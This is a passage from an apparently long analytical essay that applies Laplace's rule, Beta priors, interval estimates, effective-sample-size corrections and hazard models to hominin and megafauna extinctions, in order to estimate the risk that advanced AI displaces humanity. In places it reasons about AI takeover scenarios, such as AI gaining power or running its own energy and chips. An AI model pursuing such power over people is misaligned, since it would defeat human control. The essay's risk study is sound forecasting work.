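4. Drop one more dot for the next trial. Every object landed at random in the same way, so before anyone measures the gaps, the new dot is equally likely to fall into any of them.
5. If s of the earlier dots are to the left of the marker, then s + 1 of the gaps are too. The chance that the new dot is a loss is therefore (s + 1)/(n + 2).

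With three losses in three trials, all three dots are to the left of the marker. Four of the five gaps are also to its left, so the chance that the next trial is a loss is 4/5, or 80 per cent.

Calculus gives the same answer. Each possible rate gets a weight equal to the chance that it would have produced the observed count, and the estimate is the weighted average of the rates:

P(next trial is a loss) = ∫ p × pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dp / ∫ pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dp = (s + 1)/(n + 2)

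Both integrals run from 0 to 1. After three losses in three, a rate of 90 per cent has 729 times the weight of a rate of 10 per cent, since 0.9³ is 729 times 0.1³. The average is 80 per cent and not 100 because the low rates still have some weight.

Laplace illustrated the rule with sunrises. He took recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and offered odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. John Venn, John Maynard Keynes and many others ridiculed the rule, according to Zabell's history of it, *The Rule of Succession* (1989).

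Zabell shows that Laplace's rule doesn't require the endless supply of trials assumed in the derivation, which matters here because only a few hominin species ever existed. In 1918 the philosopher C. D. Broad considered an urn with a fixed number of black and white balls, every mixture being equally likely, from which someone draws balls without putting them back. If every ball drawn so far has been black, the chance that the next is black is the same as under Laplace's rule, however many balls the urn holds. The Swiss mathematicians Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier had found the same result in 1799.

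Broad was more interested in how far a run of identical results supports a general law. If the first n draws are all black, the chance that all N balls are black is only (n + 1)/(N + 1). After three losses in three cases, the chance that the next ten incumbents would all be lost is 4/14, or 29 per cent. A forecaster who accepts an 80 per cent chance of loss in the next case therefore still has little reason to believe that a more capable newcomer always displaces the incumbent.

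### Beta priors and Jeffreys' rule

To get Laplace's estimate, a forecaster adds one imaginary loss and one imaginary survival to the real cases, then calculates the share that are losses. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a guide to Davidson's report, explains the rule this way and calls the additions virtual successes (here, losses) and virtual failures (survivals).

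She can add other numbers of imaginary cases. If she adds a losses and b survivals, the estimate becomes

(a + s) / (a + b + n)

A Beta(a, b) prior gives each possible loss rate p a weight proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. After counting s losses in n cases, we update the prior by adding the losses to a and the survivals to b, which gives Beta(a + s, b + n − s). Both a and b must be greater than zero, but they don't have to be whole numbers.

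Laplace's rule is the case where a and b are both 1. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed setting both to one half, which gives

(s + 0.5) / (n + 1)

Jeffreys' prior puts more weight than Laplace's on rates close to 0 and 100 per cent. It suits someone who suspects that encounters of this kind nearly always end the same way but doesn't know which way. It is also equivalent to one imaginary case, rather than Laplace's two, so the real cases outweigh it sooner.

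These formulas also work with fractional losses. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that *Homo sapiens* caused the Neanderthals' disappearance, a 50 per cent chance for the Denisovans and a 20 per cent chance for *Homo floresiensis* (the figures are invented). The expected number of losses is 1.4, and Laplace's rule gives 2.4/5, or 48 per cent. Doubts about attribution alone therefore lower the estimate from 80 to 48 per cent.

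### Four counts compared

The table applies each method to the two scorings of the three hominins, Freitas-Groff's 1 in 18 and the great apes.

| Count | Raw share | Laplace | Jeffreys | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 3 (hominins, absorption counted as a loss) | 100% | 80% | 87.5% | 29 to 100% |
| 1 in 3 (hominins, only extinction without descendants) | 33% | 40% | 37.5% | 1 to 91% |
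| 1 in 18 (species of *Homo*) | 5.6% | 10% | 7.9% | 0.1 to 27% |
| 0 in 7 (living great apes) | 0% | 11% | 6.3% | 0 to 41% |

Both rules move the raw share towards 50 per cent, and Laplace's moves it further, so they lower the estimate for 3 in 3 and raise the other three. The two rules differ by at most 7.5 percentage points here, much less than the 40-point gap between the two ways of scoring the same three hominins under Laplace's rule.

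The estimates are also sensitive to a single new case. If palaeontologists found a fourth hominin that had certainly met *Homo sapiens* and had also disappeared, Laplace's estimate would rise from 80 to 83 per cent. If the fourth had survived, it would fall to 67 per cent.

The last column shows the range of loss rates that are reasonably compatible with each count. At the lower limit, the chance of seeing at least that many losses is 2.5 per cent, and at the upper limit, the chance of seeing that many or fewer is 2.5 per cent. For 3 in 3, the lower limit is the rate p that solves p³ = 0.025, which is 29 per cent. The upper limit is 100 per cent, because no rate is too high to produce three losses in three. For 0 in 7, the upper limit solves (1 − p)⁷ = 0.025, which gives 41 per cent.

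Statisticians call this the exact or Clopper–Pearson interval. If someone repeated the count many times with fresh trials at the same true rate, at least 95 per cent of the intervals would contain that rate. A forecaster still needs a prior to claim that the rate has a 95 per cent probability of lying within any particular interval.

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, call the exact interval "wastefully conservative" because it is usually wider than it needs to be. For samples of 40 or fewer, they recommend one of two alternatives, one of which comes from Jeffreys' prior. Their tables give 0 to 29 per cent for 0 in 7, and 0.6 to 23 per cent for 1 in 18. These intervals are narrower than the exact ones, but still too wide to be of much use in forecasting the loss rate.

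Brown and colleagues mainly criticise the interval in most introductory textbooks, which takes the raw share and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share)/n). It fails badly on counts like these. For 3 in 3 the square root is zero, so the interval runs from 100 to 100 per cent, which wrongly implies that three cases leave no uncertainty. For 1 in 3 it runs from −20 to 87 per cent. It can also fail in large samples when losses are rare. Brown and colleagues found that with a true rate of 0.5 per cent and 592 trials, the supposed 95 per cent interval contains the true rate only 79 per cent of the time.

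All these intervals account only for random variation, assuming that the cases are independent and each has the same chance of loss. They don't account for mistakes about which species met *Homo sapiens*, which outcomes are losses, or what caused them. They also cover only the loss rate among past incumbents, and don't account for differences between those incumbents and humanity facing AI.

The 1 in 18 count has the narrowest interval in the table, but that interval is misleading. The count is the least defensible as a set of encounters, because many of the 18 species never met *Homo sapiens*. Including those species increases n and so narrows the interval, but adds no evidence about what happens when a species does meet *Homo sapiens*. With only the two hominins whose DNA proves contact, the exact interval is 16 to 100 per cent if absorption counts as a loss and 0 to 84 per cent if it doesn't.

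### Davidson's criticism of Laplace's rule

Before the first trial, s and n are both zero, and Laplace's rule gives 1/2. Davidson objects that this is far too high for many events that have never happened. He applied the rule to the development of AGI, treating each year since 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun, as a trial. In 1956, the rule would have given a 50 per cent probability of AGI within a year and a 91 per cent probability within ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast, and the rule doesn't take this into account. The high starting figure also raises later estimates, because they are reached by adjusting it downwards for each year of failure.

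The same fault affects estimates of catastrophe. *A toy model for technological existential risk* treats each new technology as a ball drawn from an urn in which a black ball would destroy humanity. After n draws without a black ball, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) that the next one is black. For the hundred harmless inventions behind Alexander's 0 per cent base rate, that is 1/102, or about 1 per cent. Over the following hundred inventions, the rule implies about a 50 per cent chance that at least one kills everyone. These estimates are above zero only because Laplace's prior adds one imaginary catastrophe to a record that contains none.

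Davidson describes a Beta prior by two numbers. The first-trial probability, a/(a + b), is the estimate before any trial, and the number of virtual successes, a, controls how fast the estimate changes. He proposes choosing the first-trial probability from reference classes or common sense, and for AGI he favours a value between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 per year.

He was writing about when AGI will arrive, not whether it would be fatal, but his criticism clearly applies to the great apes. Laplace's rule gives 11 per cent for 0 in 7 mostly because it starts from 50 per cent, and a forecaster who thought extinction unlikely from the outset would get a much lower number. The criticism is less straightforward for 3 in 3, where losses have happened and Laplace's rule brings the estimate down from 100 per cent. A lower starting probability would bring it down further, but how much depends mostly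 on how firmly the forecaster holds that starting probability.

### How firmly to hold a low prior

Suppose a forecaster initially thinks an incumbent has a 1 per cent chance of losing. Many Beta priors have that average. Beta(1, 99) is equivalent to 100 imaginary cases, one of them a loss, so 3 losses in 3 real cases raise the estimate only to 4/103, or 3.9 per cent. Beta(0.01, 0.99) is equivalent to a single imaginary case, so the same three losses raise the estimate to 3.01/4, or 75 per cent.

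The next table shows how the estimate changes with the strength of the prior. Every row starts at 1 per cent.

| Prior | After 3 in 3 | After 1 in 18 | After 0 in 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(10, 990) | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.99% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 3.9% | 1.7% | 0.93% |
| Beta(0.5, 49.5) | 6.6% | 2.2% | 0.88% |
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 24% | 3.9% | 0.59% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 75% | 5.3% | 0.13% |

The two extreme priors have the same average but express very different beliefs. Someone with Beta(1, 99) is confident that the loss rate is low, and gives only about a 1 in 34,000 chance that it is above 10 per cent. Someone with Beta(0.01, 0.99) thinks the rate is probably negligible, with an 87 per cent chance that it is below one in a million, but gives a 2.3 per cent chance that it is above 10 per cent. After three losses, this second person finds negligible rates almost impossible to believe, and most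 of their probability moves to high rates.

Davidson found that his AGI forecasts changed little when he varied the number of virtual successes between 0.5 and 1, the range he prefers. But he was updating only on failures to develop AGI, which can only lower an estimate that is already small. The hominin count includes losses, which can raise the estimate a great deal, so the strength of the prior matters much more for hominins than it did for AGI. After three losses in three cases, his preferred range would give a probability of 3.9 to 6.6 per cent. However, he chose that range by asking what size of update seems reasonable after decades without AGI, which does not justify using it for species.

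His general advice on how strong to make the prior applies better here. If a new case closely resembles one reference class whose members are all alike, a forecaster can be confident about the rate and should use a strong prior. A weak prior is better if the case might belong to several classes that differ from one another.

Ecology gives a reason for a strong prior that extinction is unlikely. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* reports that the fossil record shows roughly one extinction per species per million years, which is a 1 per cent chance over a 10,000-year encounter. The paper also explains that most predators don't exterminate their prey because the prey evolve better defences as the predators improve, and because predators starve when prey become scarce, which lets the prey recover. Similarly, a disease that kills too many of its hosts runs out of animals to infect.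 These processes have operated across a vast number of species, so confidence in a low rate seems reasonable.

Under Steinhardt's explanation, however, a predator can still cause extinctions if it enters an environment where the prey haven't adapted to it, and if it eats enough other things to survive when one kind of prey runs out. *Homo sapiens* met both conditions in much of the world. The low background rate comes mainly from species that never faced such a newcomer, so it gives little reason to be confident that those that did would survive. If AI came to run its own supply of energy and chips, it could survive without humans, just as human hunters could survive without mammoths.

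The argument for a weak prior is that newcomers differ from one another as much as people differ from the other apes. A forecaster who expects most newcomers to be nearly harmless and a few to be very dangerous would use a prior like Beta(0.01, 0.99).

The cases themselves can help her choose between the two priors. Under Beta(1, 99), the chance of seeing three losses in three is

(1/100) × (2/101) × (3/102)

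which is about 1 in 172,000. Under Beta(0.01, 0.99) it is about 1 in 296. Three losses are surprising on either prior, but they are roughly 580 times as likely on the weak one. Davidson uses this kind of comparison to combine several priors, giving each an initial weight and then shifting weight towards those that made the evidence less surprising. A forecaster who was 99 per cent sure of Beta(1, 99) and gave only 1 per cent to Beta(0.01, 0.99) would end up with 85 per cent of her weight on the weak prior after three losses. Her combined estimate would be 65 per cent.

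Anyone who has any real doubt about the strong prior will therefore find it hard to keep a low estimate after 3 losses in 3 cases. A sceptic would do better to dispute the count. The evidence for a high rate weakens quickly if one of the three never met *Homo sapiens*, died out for other reasons, or was absorbed and so should not count as a loss.

The prior matters less with hundreds of cases. Applied to the 151 extinctions among 292 large mammals, Laplace's rule gives 51.7 per cent, the same as the raw share, and even a Beta(1, 99) prior gives 39 per cent. Both estimates assume that the species are independent cases, but many died out in the same places at the same time.

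### What the formulas assume

All these rules assume a fixed loss rate, but among mammals the rate varied enormously with body size. A forecaster can treat the overall rate as an average across different kinds of incumbent, but then she has to assume that humanity is typical of them. The rate may also depend on decisions people have yet to make about how to design and control AI.

The trials must also be exchangeable, Bruno de Finetti's term for outcomes whose order doesn't affect their probability. For example, loss, loss, survival must be as probable as survival, loss, loss. Zabell shows that Laplace's rule can be derived from exchangeability without referring to an unknown rate, provided that every possible total number of losses is equally likely beforehand. This is useful to anyone who finds it odd to speak of the "true rate" at which species lose to newcomers.

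The order of encounters does seem to matter, though, since Neanderthals outlasted the first *Homo sapiens* groups in the Levant but not the later ones. If newcomers become more dangerous as their technology improves, later encounters are better evidence about AI than early ones, and a rule that weights them equally will underestimate the risk from a capable AI.

Davidson admits that a constant chance of success is unrealistic for AI research. He defends the simplification by comparing it with a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. After a few decades, the two models' chances of success on the next trial differed by less than a factor of two. The defence works because both models start from similar inputs and neither assumes how many steps remain. No comparable check exists for species encounters, where nobody can say which changes to a newcomer would matter.

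For AI, the hardest assumption to defend is that the new case comes from the same process as the old ones. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from other drivers in the same city because they use the same roads and similar cars. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* uses this example to argue that existential risk from AI has no reference class at all. If so, none of the estimates in this section apply to it. *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* similarly distinguishes a stated probability of AI doom from the probability that a bridge will collapse, though its author favours quantifying uncertainty in general.

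The objection is strong against anyone who presents 80 per cent as a measured risk. In all three hominin cases the newcomer was *Homo sapiens*, so they can directly show only how dangerous *Homo sapiens* was to its relatives. AI would be a different newcomer, made of different materials and built by the incumbent species. Still, a forecaster can give the cases partial weight. Suppose she starts with a Beta(0.01, 0.99) prior, which puts the risk at 1 per cent, and thinks it 50 per cent likely that AI would be about as dangerous to humans as *Homo sapiens* was to other hominins. If it would be, the three losses raise her estimate to 75 per cent; otherwise it stays at 1 per cent. Her overall estimate is then 0.5 × 75 + 0.5 × 1, or 38 per cent. The 50 per cent is her own judgement about AI and can't be derived from hominin fossils, however many are found.

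## Cases that are not independent and were not chosen at random

The three lost hominins and the 292 large mammals all met the same newcomer, *Homo sapiens*, so they carry less information than their number implies. Laplace's rule ignores this and counts the three hominins as separate pieces of evidence, as if each had met a different newcomer. The cases may also give the wrong rate, because nobody chose them at random.

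### Many incumbents, one newcomer

Every extinction caused by *Homo sapiens* involves the same newcomer. A hundred mammal species that *Homo sapiens* wiped out are therefore strong evidence about *Homo sapiens* but weak evidence about more intelligent newcomers in general.

Suppose there are two kinds of newcomer. A destructive one eliminates 90 per cent of the incumbents it meets, and a mild one eliminates 10 per cent (both figures are invented). A forecaster does not know what share of newcomers are destructive, so she treats every share as equally likely. Before she knows of any encounter, she gives an incumbent a 50 per cent chance of being eliminated.

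She then learns that one newcomer met three incumbents and that all three died out. She can now be 99.9 per cent sure that this newcomer is destructive, and she gives the next incumbent it meets a 90 per cent chance of loss. But she has seen only one newcomer. By Laplace's rule, her estimate of the share that are destructive rises from 1/2 to about 2/3, so the chance that a different newcomer eliminates an incumbent is

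2/3 × 90% + 1/3 × 10% = 63%

The first loss alone would have raised this figure to 61 per cent, and a hundred losses to the same newcomer would have raised it only to 63.

The forecaster treats the three incumbents as exchangeable, since the order of the losses doesn't change her probabilities. They are not independent, because each loss makes the others more likely. De Finetti proved that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves like independent trials with a single unknown rate. For the species that met *Homo sapiens*, that rate describes *Homo sapiens*. To use it for AI, the forecaster has to assume that she could swap *Homo sapiens* and AI without changing her probabilities.

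### Pseudoreplication

Ecologists call it pseudoreplication when someone treats dependent cases as if they were independent. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, illustrated it with maple leaves rotting in a lake. An ecologist wants to know whether the leaves rot at different rates at depths of 1 metre and 10 metres. She leaves eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth and finds a clear difference. She has shown that the two spots differ, but two spots at the same depth might differ just as much. To compare the depths, she needs bags at several spots at each depth.

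Hurlbert reviewed 176 experimental studies and found the error in 27 per cent of them, and in 48 per cent of those that used statistical tests. He wrote that in studies that only take measurements, the error often happens because the researcher samples a smaller space than the hypothesis covers. A hypothesis about more intelligent newcomers covers many possible newcomers, but the species record includes only one, Homo sapiens.

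Schank argues in *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?* that these concerns come from misunderstandings of hypothesis testing, randomisation and statistical independence. His argument is about research design, where an investigator can use controls and assign treatments at random. Nobody randomly assigned newcomers to continents, so the species count would be hard to defend in the same way.

### The effective number of cases

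The effective number of cases is the number of independent cases that would be as informative as the correlated ones. For n cases with the same correlation r between every pair, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If r is 0, each case counts in full. If r is 1, all the cases have the same outcome and together count as one.

Even a small correlation within groups matters when the groups are large. Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce (2004), in *What Is an Intracluster Correlation Coefficient?*, describe a trial in which four doctors recruit 32 patients each. The correlation between patients of the same doctor is just 0.017, but the 128 patients provide only as much information as 84 independent ones. This reduces the trial's chance of detecting the effect it was designed to find from 80 to 61 per cent.

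The next table applies the formula to the three hominins, with absorption counted as a loss. If r is 0.5, they count as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 cases, and Laplace's rule gives 2.5/3.5.

| Correlation | Effective cases | Laplace's estimate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 80% | 29 to 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 71% | 9 to 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 67% | 2.5 to 100% |

Correlation lowers the estimate by at most 13 percentage points, but it widens the interval to cover almost every possible rate. Using the effective number in Laplace's rule is an approximation, because the formula for the effective number describes how precisely one can estimate an average. The approximation is good enough here, given how little anyone knows about r.

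The effect is even greater for the large mammals. With r at 0.1, the 292 species count as 9.7 cases. A list of only 180 species would count as 9.5, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, or 10. Laplace's estimate stays close to 52 per cent, but the exact interval widens from about 46 to 58 per cent for 151 losses in 292 independent cases to about 19 to 81 per cent for 5 in 10.

Statisticians calculate r by dividing the variance between groups by the total variance. Suppose the destructive and mild newcomers are equally common. Their loss rates are each 40 points from the average of 50 per cent, so the variance between newcomers is 0.4², or 0.16. The total variance is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, which makes r 0.64. The fossil record can't show how much newcomers differ because it has only one, *Homo sapiens*, so a forecaster has to choose r by judgement.

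Killip and colleagues advise researchers to add new groups before adding members to existing ones. With r at 0.5, adding a fourth hominin that met *Homo sapiens* would raise the effective number of cases only from 1.5 to 1.6, while adding an incumbent that met an unrelated newcomer would raise it to 2.5.

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff also considered newcomers other than *Homo sapiens*, including invasive mammals. He averaged two projections and estimated that one invasive mammal will eventually eliminate about 0.3 per cent of species. He also mentions cyanobacteria, which may have set off a global ice age, and burrowing worms, which may have wiped out much of the earliest animal life. None of these newcomers won through general intelligence. Many invasive mammals also arrived on human ships, so those cases are not fully independent of people.

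### Related species

The incumbents' outcomes are also correlated because the species are related. For example, mammoths and mastodons both inherited slow breeding from their ancestors, so it is not surprising that hunting endangered both.

Biologists have studied how much this kind of relatedness matters. Ané (2008), in *Analysis of comparative data with hierarchical autocorrelation*, assumed that a trait drifts at random along the branches of a family tree and calculated how well living species reveal its value in their common ancestor. In one tree, 49 mammal species were worth only about 6 independent ones. Adding more species can't push the number past a ceiling of

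k × T / t

where k is the number of branches leaving the common ancestor, t is the length of the shortest of them and T is the time from the ancestor to the present. If two branches leave the ancestor and the shorter one lasts a third of that time before splitting, the ceiling is 6, however many species researchers measure.

Ané's figures are for reconstructing an ancestor, so they can't be applied directly to a count of extinctions, but her advice on sampling is still useful. She found that 15 species were nearly as informative as the whole tree if they came from branches that separated early. Someone counting lost mammals would similarly learn more from one ground sloth, one elephant and one giant kangaroo than from three kinds of elephant.

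Bartoszek (2015), in *Phylogenetic effective sample size*, repeats a stricter warning from earlier work that, for a trait with distinct types, the effective sample size can't exceed the number of times the trait changed independently. If the relevant trait is human-level general intelligence, it has evolved once among the species in these counts. By analogy, the record contains one test of how such intelligence affects other species, even though hundreds of species encountered it.

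### Whether continents are separate tests

The staggered extinctions in Australia, the Americas, Madagascar and New Zealand are good evidence that people caused many of them, but much weaker evidence about AI risk. The people who settled New Zealand had better boats and tools than the first Australians, but both groups had human brains, language and large-scale cooperation. These cases are like the bags in Hurlbert's example, placed at several spots in the same lake. The ecologist can use them to compare depths in that lake but can't generalise to other lakes.

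Loss rates differed greatly between continents, so species on the same continent tended to have the same outcome. The highest rate in any sub-Saharan country was 13 per cent, while South America lost about 80 per cent of its large species. These figures use different definitions of a large animal, so they give only a rough value for r. If each place made up half the record, the average rate would be 46.5 per cent, and each place's rate would differ from it by 33.5 points. Then r would be 0.335² / (0.465 × 0.535), or about 0.45, much higher than the 0.1 used for the mammals above.

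A count can allow for both kinds of correlation. Suppose 180 species live on five landmasses, 36 on each, and r is 0.45 within a landmass. If different landmasses are independent, each counts as 36/(1 + 35 × 0.45), or 2.15 cases, and the total is 10.7. If sharing a newcomer also produces a correlation of 0.1 between species on different landmasses, the total becomes

180 / (1 + 35 × 0.45 + 144 × 0.1) = 5.8

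The 144 is the number of species on the other four landmasses. The continents count as more than one case if the correlation between them is low. But if nearly everything about an encounter depends on who the newcomer is, they count as hardly more than one, because the newcomer was Homo sapiens each time.

A forecaster could exclude Africa on the grounds that its animals had adapted to hominins. The remaining continents have more similar loss rates, so r within them would fall, but the overall loss rate would rise.

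### Choosing the newcomer by its success

Correlation hardly changes the estimate for mammals, but selection can change an estimate a lot. People use *Homo sapiens* as the example of an intelligent newcomer because it became dominant. Suppose there have been twenty capable newcomers, and one eliminated 80 per cent of its incumbents while the other nineteen eliminated 5 per cent each (again, invented figures). The average is 8.75 per cent, but anyone who looks only at the dominant one gets 80 per cent. The rate for *Homo sapiens* is likewise too high as an estimate for capable newcomers in general.

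The remedy is to list newcomers by their capabilities before looking at what they did. Freitas-Groff attempts something like this by averaging the losses humans caused across intelligent species. He divides the 50 per cent loss of megafauna by the eight living species of great ape, including humans, to get 6.25 per cent, and by about 450 primate species to get 0.11 per cent.

He includes only living species in the division, to avoid counting very short-lived ones. This also leaves out *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals, which were probably closer to *Homo sapiens* in ability than any living ape is. Adding ten extinct hominins would lower his 6.25 per cent to 2.8 per cent if none of them caused extinctions, but early hominins may have killed off some of Africa's large animals.

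Alexander's dozen successions in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* follow a line of supposed ancestors leading to living people, so they are not a fair sample, even though each has a different newcomer. Every extinct ancestor of a living species has been replaced, and the same method would give a replacement rate of 100 per cent for horses. A fair count would also include side branches, where an older species might have outlived a newer one.

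### Newcomers that failed

Archaeologists are more likely to find the arrivals that succeeded, because a group that takes over a continent leaves thousands of sites, while one that dies out after a few generations leaves few bones or tools. This makes the estimated loss rate per meeting too high.

Researchers could correct for undetected failed arrivals if they knew how often these are missed. Suppose they have found three arrivals that displaced the incumbents and one that failed, so the incumbents lost in 75 per cent of known cases. If failed arrivals are only a quarter as likely to be found as successful ones, the known failure represents about four, and the corrected rate is 3 in 7, or 43 per cent. Nobody knows the actual detection rate. New sites and ancient DNA have revealed some failures, such as the early *Homo sapiens* groups in the Levant and France, but a group that left neither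 bones nor descendants may never be found.

### Counting by the winners

The people doing the counting belong to the species that survived. Suppose that a newcomer meets an incumbent on each of ten planets. The newcomer wipes out the incumbent on four planets, the incumbent wipes out the newcomer on four, and both survive on two. The true loss rate for incumbents is 40 per cent. But if the sole survivors on eight planets all assume they were the more capable newcomer, the reported loss rate for incumbents will be 80 per cent.

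Researchers could avoid selecting cases by their outcome if they used evidence other than survival to decide which species was the newcomer and which was more capable. For Neanderthals in Europe, dates of arrival identify *Homo sapiens* as the newcomer, but apart from its survival, there is only weak evidence that it was more intelligent.

Observer selection can also make a rate too low. Human ancestors must have survived every encounter with a more capable species at least long enough to leave descendants, or nobody would be here to count. Including those encounters would add guaranteed survivals, so it is better to leave them out. Freitas-Groff raises a similar concern about natural risks such as asteroids. Observers will tend to find that long-standing risks have been low, whatever their true level.

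### Losses that left no record

Some of the hominins and animals that met *Homo sapiens* probably disappeared without leaving a trace that anyone has found. A small hominin population that *Homo sapiens* exterminated without interbreeding would have left no DNA in living people. Large animals that survived are easy to count, so the species missing from the record are mostly extinct ones, and the recorded loss rate is too low.

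The size of the error depends on which losses the forecaster counts. Suppose *Homo sapiens* met and exterminated two further hominins that nobody has found. If only extinction without descendants counts, the share of hominins lost rises from 1 in 3 to 3 in 5. If absorption also counts, the share stays at 100 per cent, and Laplace's estimate rises only from 80 to 86 per cent. DNA preserved in cave sediments may reveal some of the missing populations, but researchers would still need to show that *Homo sapiens* met them.

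Missing losses and missing failed arrivals bias the rate in opposite directions. There is no good reason to assume that they cancel out.

### The reply from stipulated superiority

A defender of the second species argument can reply that *Homo sapiens* is the right case to choose because the argument concerns AI that exceeds humans in general capability. An estimate of the damage from a magnitude 9 earthquake should be based on past earthquakes of that size, and averaging in hundreds of small tremors would make it misleading. If *Homo sapiens* is the only past newcomer that exceeded every incumbent in general capability, then averaging in chimpanzees and invasive rats would be misleading for the same reason. This is a good reply to Freitas-Groff's division by eight or 450, which applies to a typical ape or primate.

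The earthquake comparison works because seismologists measure magnitude from ground movement, not from the number of ruined buildings. The reply likewise needs a measure of capability that doesn't depend on who became dominant. Carlsmith assumes that AGIs would be "more powerful than humans", which already gives them much of the advantage that the species record might have helped predict. On that assumption, the record is relevant mainly to how a dominant species treats the others.

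The version by AI Impacts assumes only superior cognitive abilities and infers that humans would lose control, so it must also assume that ability brings power. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes that step, in which AI systems gradually gain more power and resources than people because they are far more intelligent. In a list of objections to a related argument, AI Impacts notes that power takes many forms and that greater competence may not overcome all the others. It adds that the same reasoning seems to apply to corporations, so anyone who accepts it should explain why corporations are not an existential risk.

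The early *Homo sapiens* groups that disappeared from the Levant are also a problem for the reply. They belonged to the supposedly superior species, so a defender needs evidence that they were less capable than later groups before dismissing them as weaker newcomers.

The stipulation also doesn't settle how large AI's advantage would be or what AI would want. People meeting a slightly more capable AI might be like Neanderthals meeting *Homo sapiens*, but if the gap were much larger, mammoths would be a closer comparison. *Homo sapiens* needed meat and land, and an equally dominant newcomer with other needs might have left more species alone.

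How much the reply changes the estimate depends on how similar AI is assumed to be to *Homo sapiens*. If AI would have the same loss rate, each hominin is evidence about the rate being estimated, and it doesn't matter that they all met the same newcomer. Laplace's 80 per cent can then be kept, apart from any correction for correlation caused by shared ancestry or climate. If AI only belongs to the same class of generally superior newcomers, and loss rates can differ within that class, *Homo sapiens* may count as little more than one case, which gives an estimate nearer 67 per cent and an interval from 2.5 to 100. Stipulating that AI is more capable than humans supports only the weaker claim that it belongs to the same class.

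## Choosing the timescale

Laplace's estimate of 80 per cent for the three lost hominins is the chance that an incumbent loses at some point during its encounter with the newcomer, and an encounter could last thousands of years. Forecasts about AI usually cover a few decades, so a forecaster has to decide how much of an encounter would fit into that time.

### From a whole encounter to fifty years

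The per-encounter risk is the chance of loss over a whole encounter. The hazard rate is the chance of loss per unit of time for an incumbent that has survived so far. If the hazard rate h stays constant, the chance of loss within t years is

P = 1 − e^(−ht)

To go the other way, from a risk P over an encounter of L years to a yearly hazard, the formula is

h = −ln(1 − P) / L

Suppose an encounter lasts 5,000 years and carries an 80 per cent risk of loss. If the hazard is constant, it is 1.609/5,000, or about 1 in 3,100 per year, and the chance of loss in the first 50 years is 1.6 per cent. That is about twice the 0.8 per cent we would get by spreading the risk evenly over the 5,000 years, because under a constant hazard more losses come early, while more incumbents are still alive.

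The 50-year figure also depends on the assumed length of the encounter. It is 5.6 per cent with the shortest estimate of the overlap with Neanderthals, 1,400 years, and 1.5 per cent with the longest, 5,400 years.

These figures assume that AI would act at the speed of early humans. If it acted ten times as fast, 50 calendar years with AI would correspond to 500 years of contact with early humans.

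| Speed of AI relative to early humans | Years of the encounter in 50 calendar years | Chance of loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 500 | 15% |
| 30 | 1,500 | 38% |
| 100 | 5,000 | 80% |

At 100 times the speed, the whole encounter fits into 50 years and the risk is 80 per cent again. Nobody has measured how large the speed-up would be. A computer can calculate far more than 100 times as fast as a person, but building a factory or moving an army depends on physical work that may not speed up nearly as much.

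The effect of still higher speeds is also unclear. Under a constant hazard, an incumbent that survives the first 5,000 years faces the same danger in the next 5,000, so the risk rises from 80 per cent over 5,000 years to 96 per cent over 10,000, and eventually approaches 100 per cent. But one incumbent in five might instead be able to live alongside the newcomer indefinitely, in which case a faster AI would cause the same losses sooner.

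### Why the hazard was probably not constant

Early *Homo sapiens* had small populations and simple tools, and the species became much more destructive as its population grew and its tools improved. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* dates the megafauna extinctions to between 38,050 and 2,050 BCE. Losing half of all species over those 36,000 years equals a constant hazard of about 0.1 per cent per 50 years. It also includes a projection, based on the present status of threatened species, that 16 per cent of all mammal species will die out within 100 years. That is about 8 per cent per 50 years, more than 80 times the earlier rate, even though it covers small mammals as well as large ones.

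If the hazard rises over time, most of the risk falls near the end of the encounter. Suppose the hazard doubles every 1,000 years and the total risk over 5,000 years is still 80 per cent. The chance of loss is 0.18 per cent in the first 50 years and 5.5 per cent in the last 50 for an incumbent that has survived until then, so the constant-hazard figure of 1.6 per cent is wrong for both periods.

AI's first 50 years could be more like the end of a human encounter than the beginning. Early humans had to invent farming, metalworking and industry, whereas AI would arrive in a world that already has power stations, factories and a global communications network. This is a reason not to use the lower figure for AI's first decades, even if one expects AI to start out weak and gain power gradually.

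The hazard can also appear to fall, as it may have done in Africa, if the most vulnerable incumbents die out first.

Years may be the wrong unit for measuring risk. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt wonders whether risk should be measured against population growth, economic growth or technological progress instead. World economic output has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did between the year 0 and 1900. If each doubling brought the same risk, catastrophes should be far more frequent per decade now than in the past. Steinhardt doesn't see this in his data on wars, famines and epidemics, though he would like someone to study it in more detail. Those events also differ from the displacement of one species by another, so the data can't settle which unit suits AI.

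### Cutting time into trials

A forecaster who has no fixed encounter length might apply Laplace's rule directly to years, counting each year without a loss as a survival. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) shows that the answer then depends on the length of a trial.

In their example, an imaginary region has had no earthquakes for ten years, and its architects want to know the chance of another quiet decade. Ada, the chief seismologist, treats the decade as one trial. Laplace's rule gives a 1/3 chance of an earthquake in the next trial, so the chance of a quiet decade is 2/3. Her assistant, Byron, treats each year as a trial and multiplies the chances of ten more quiet years:

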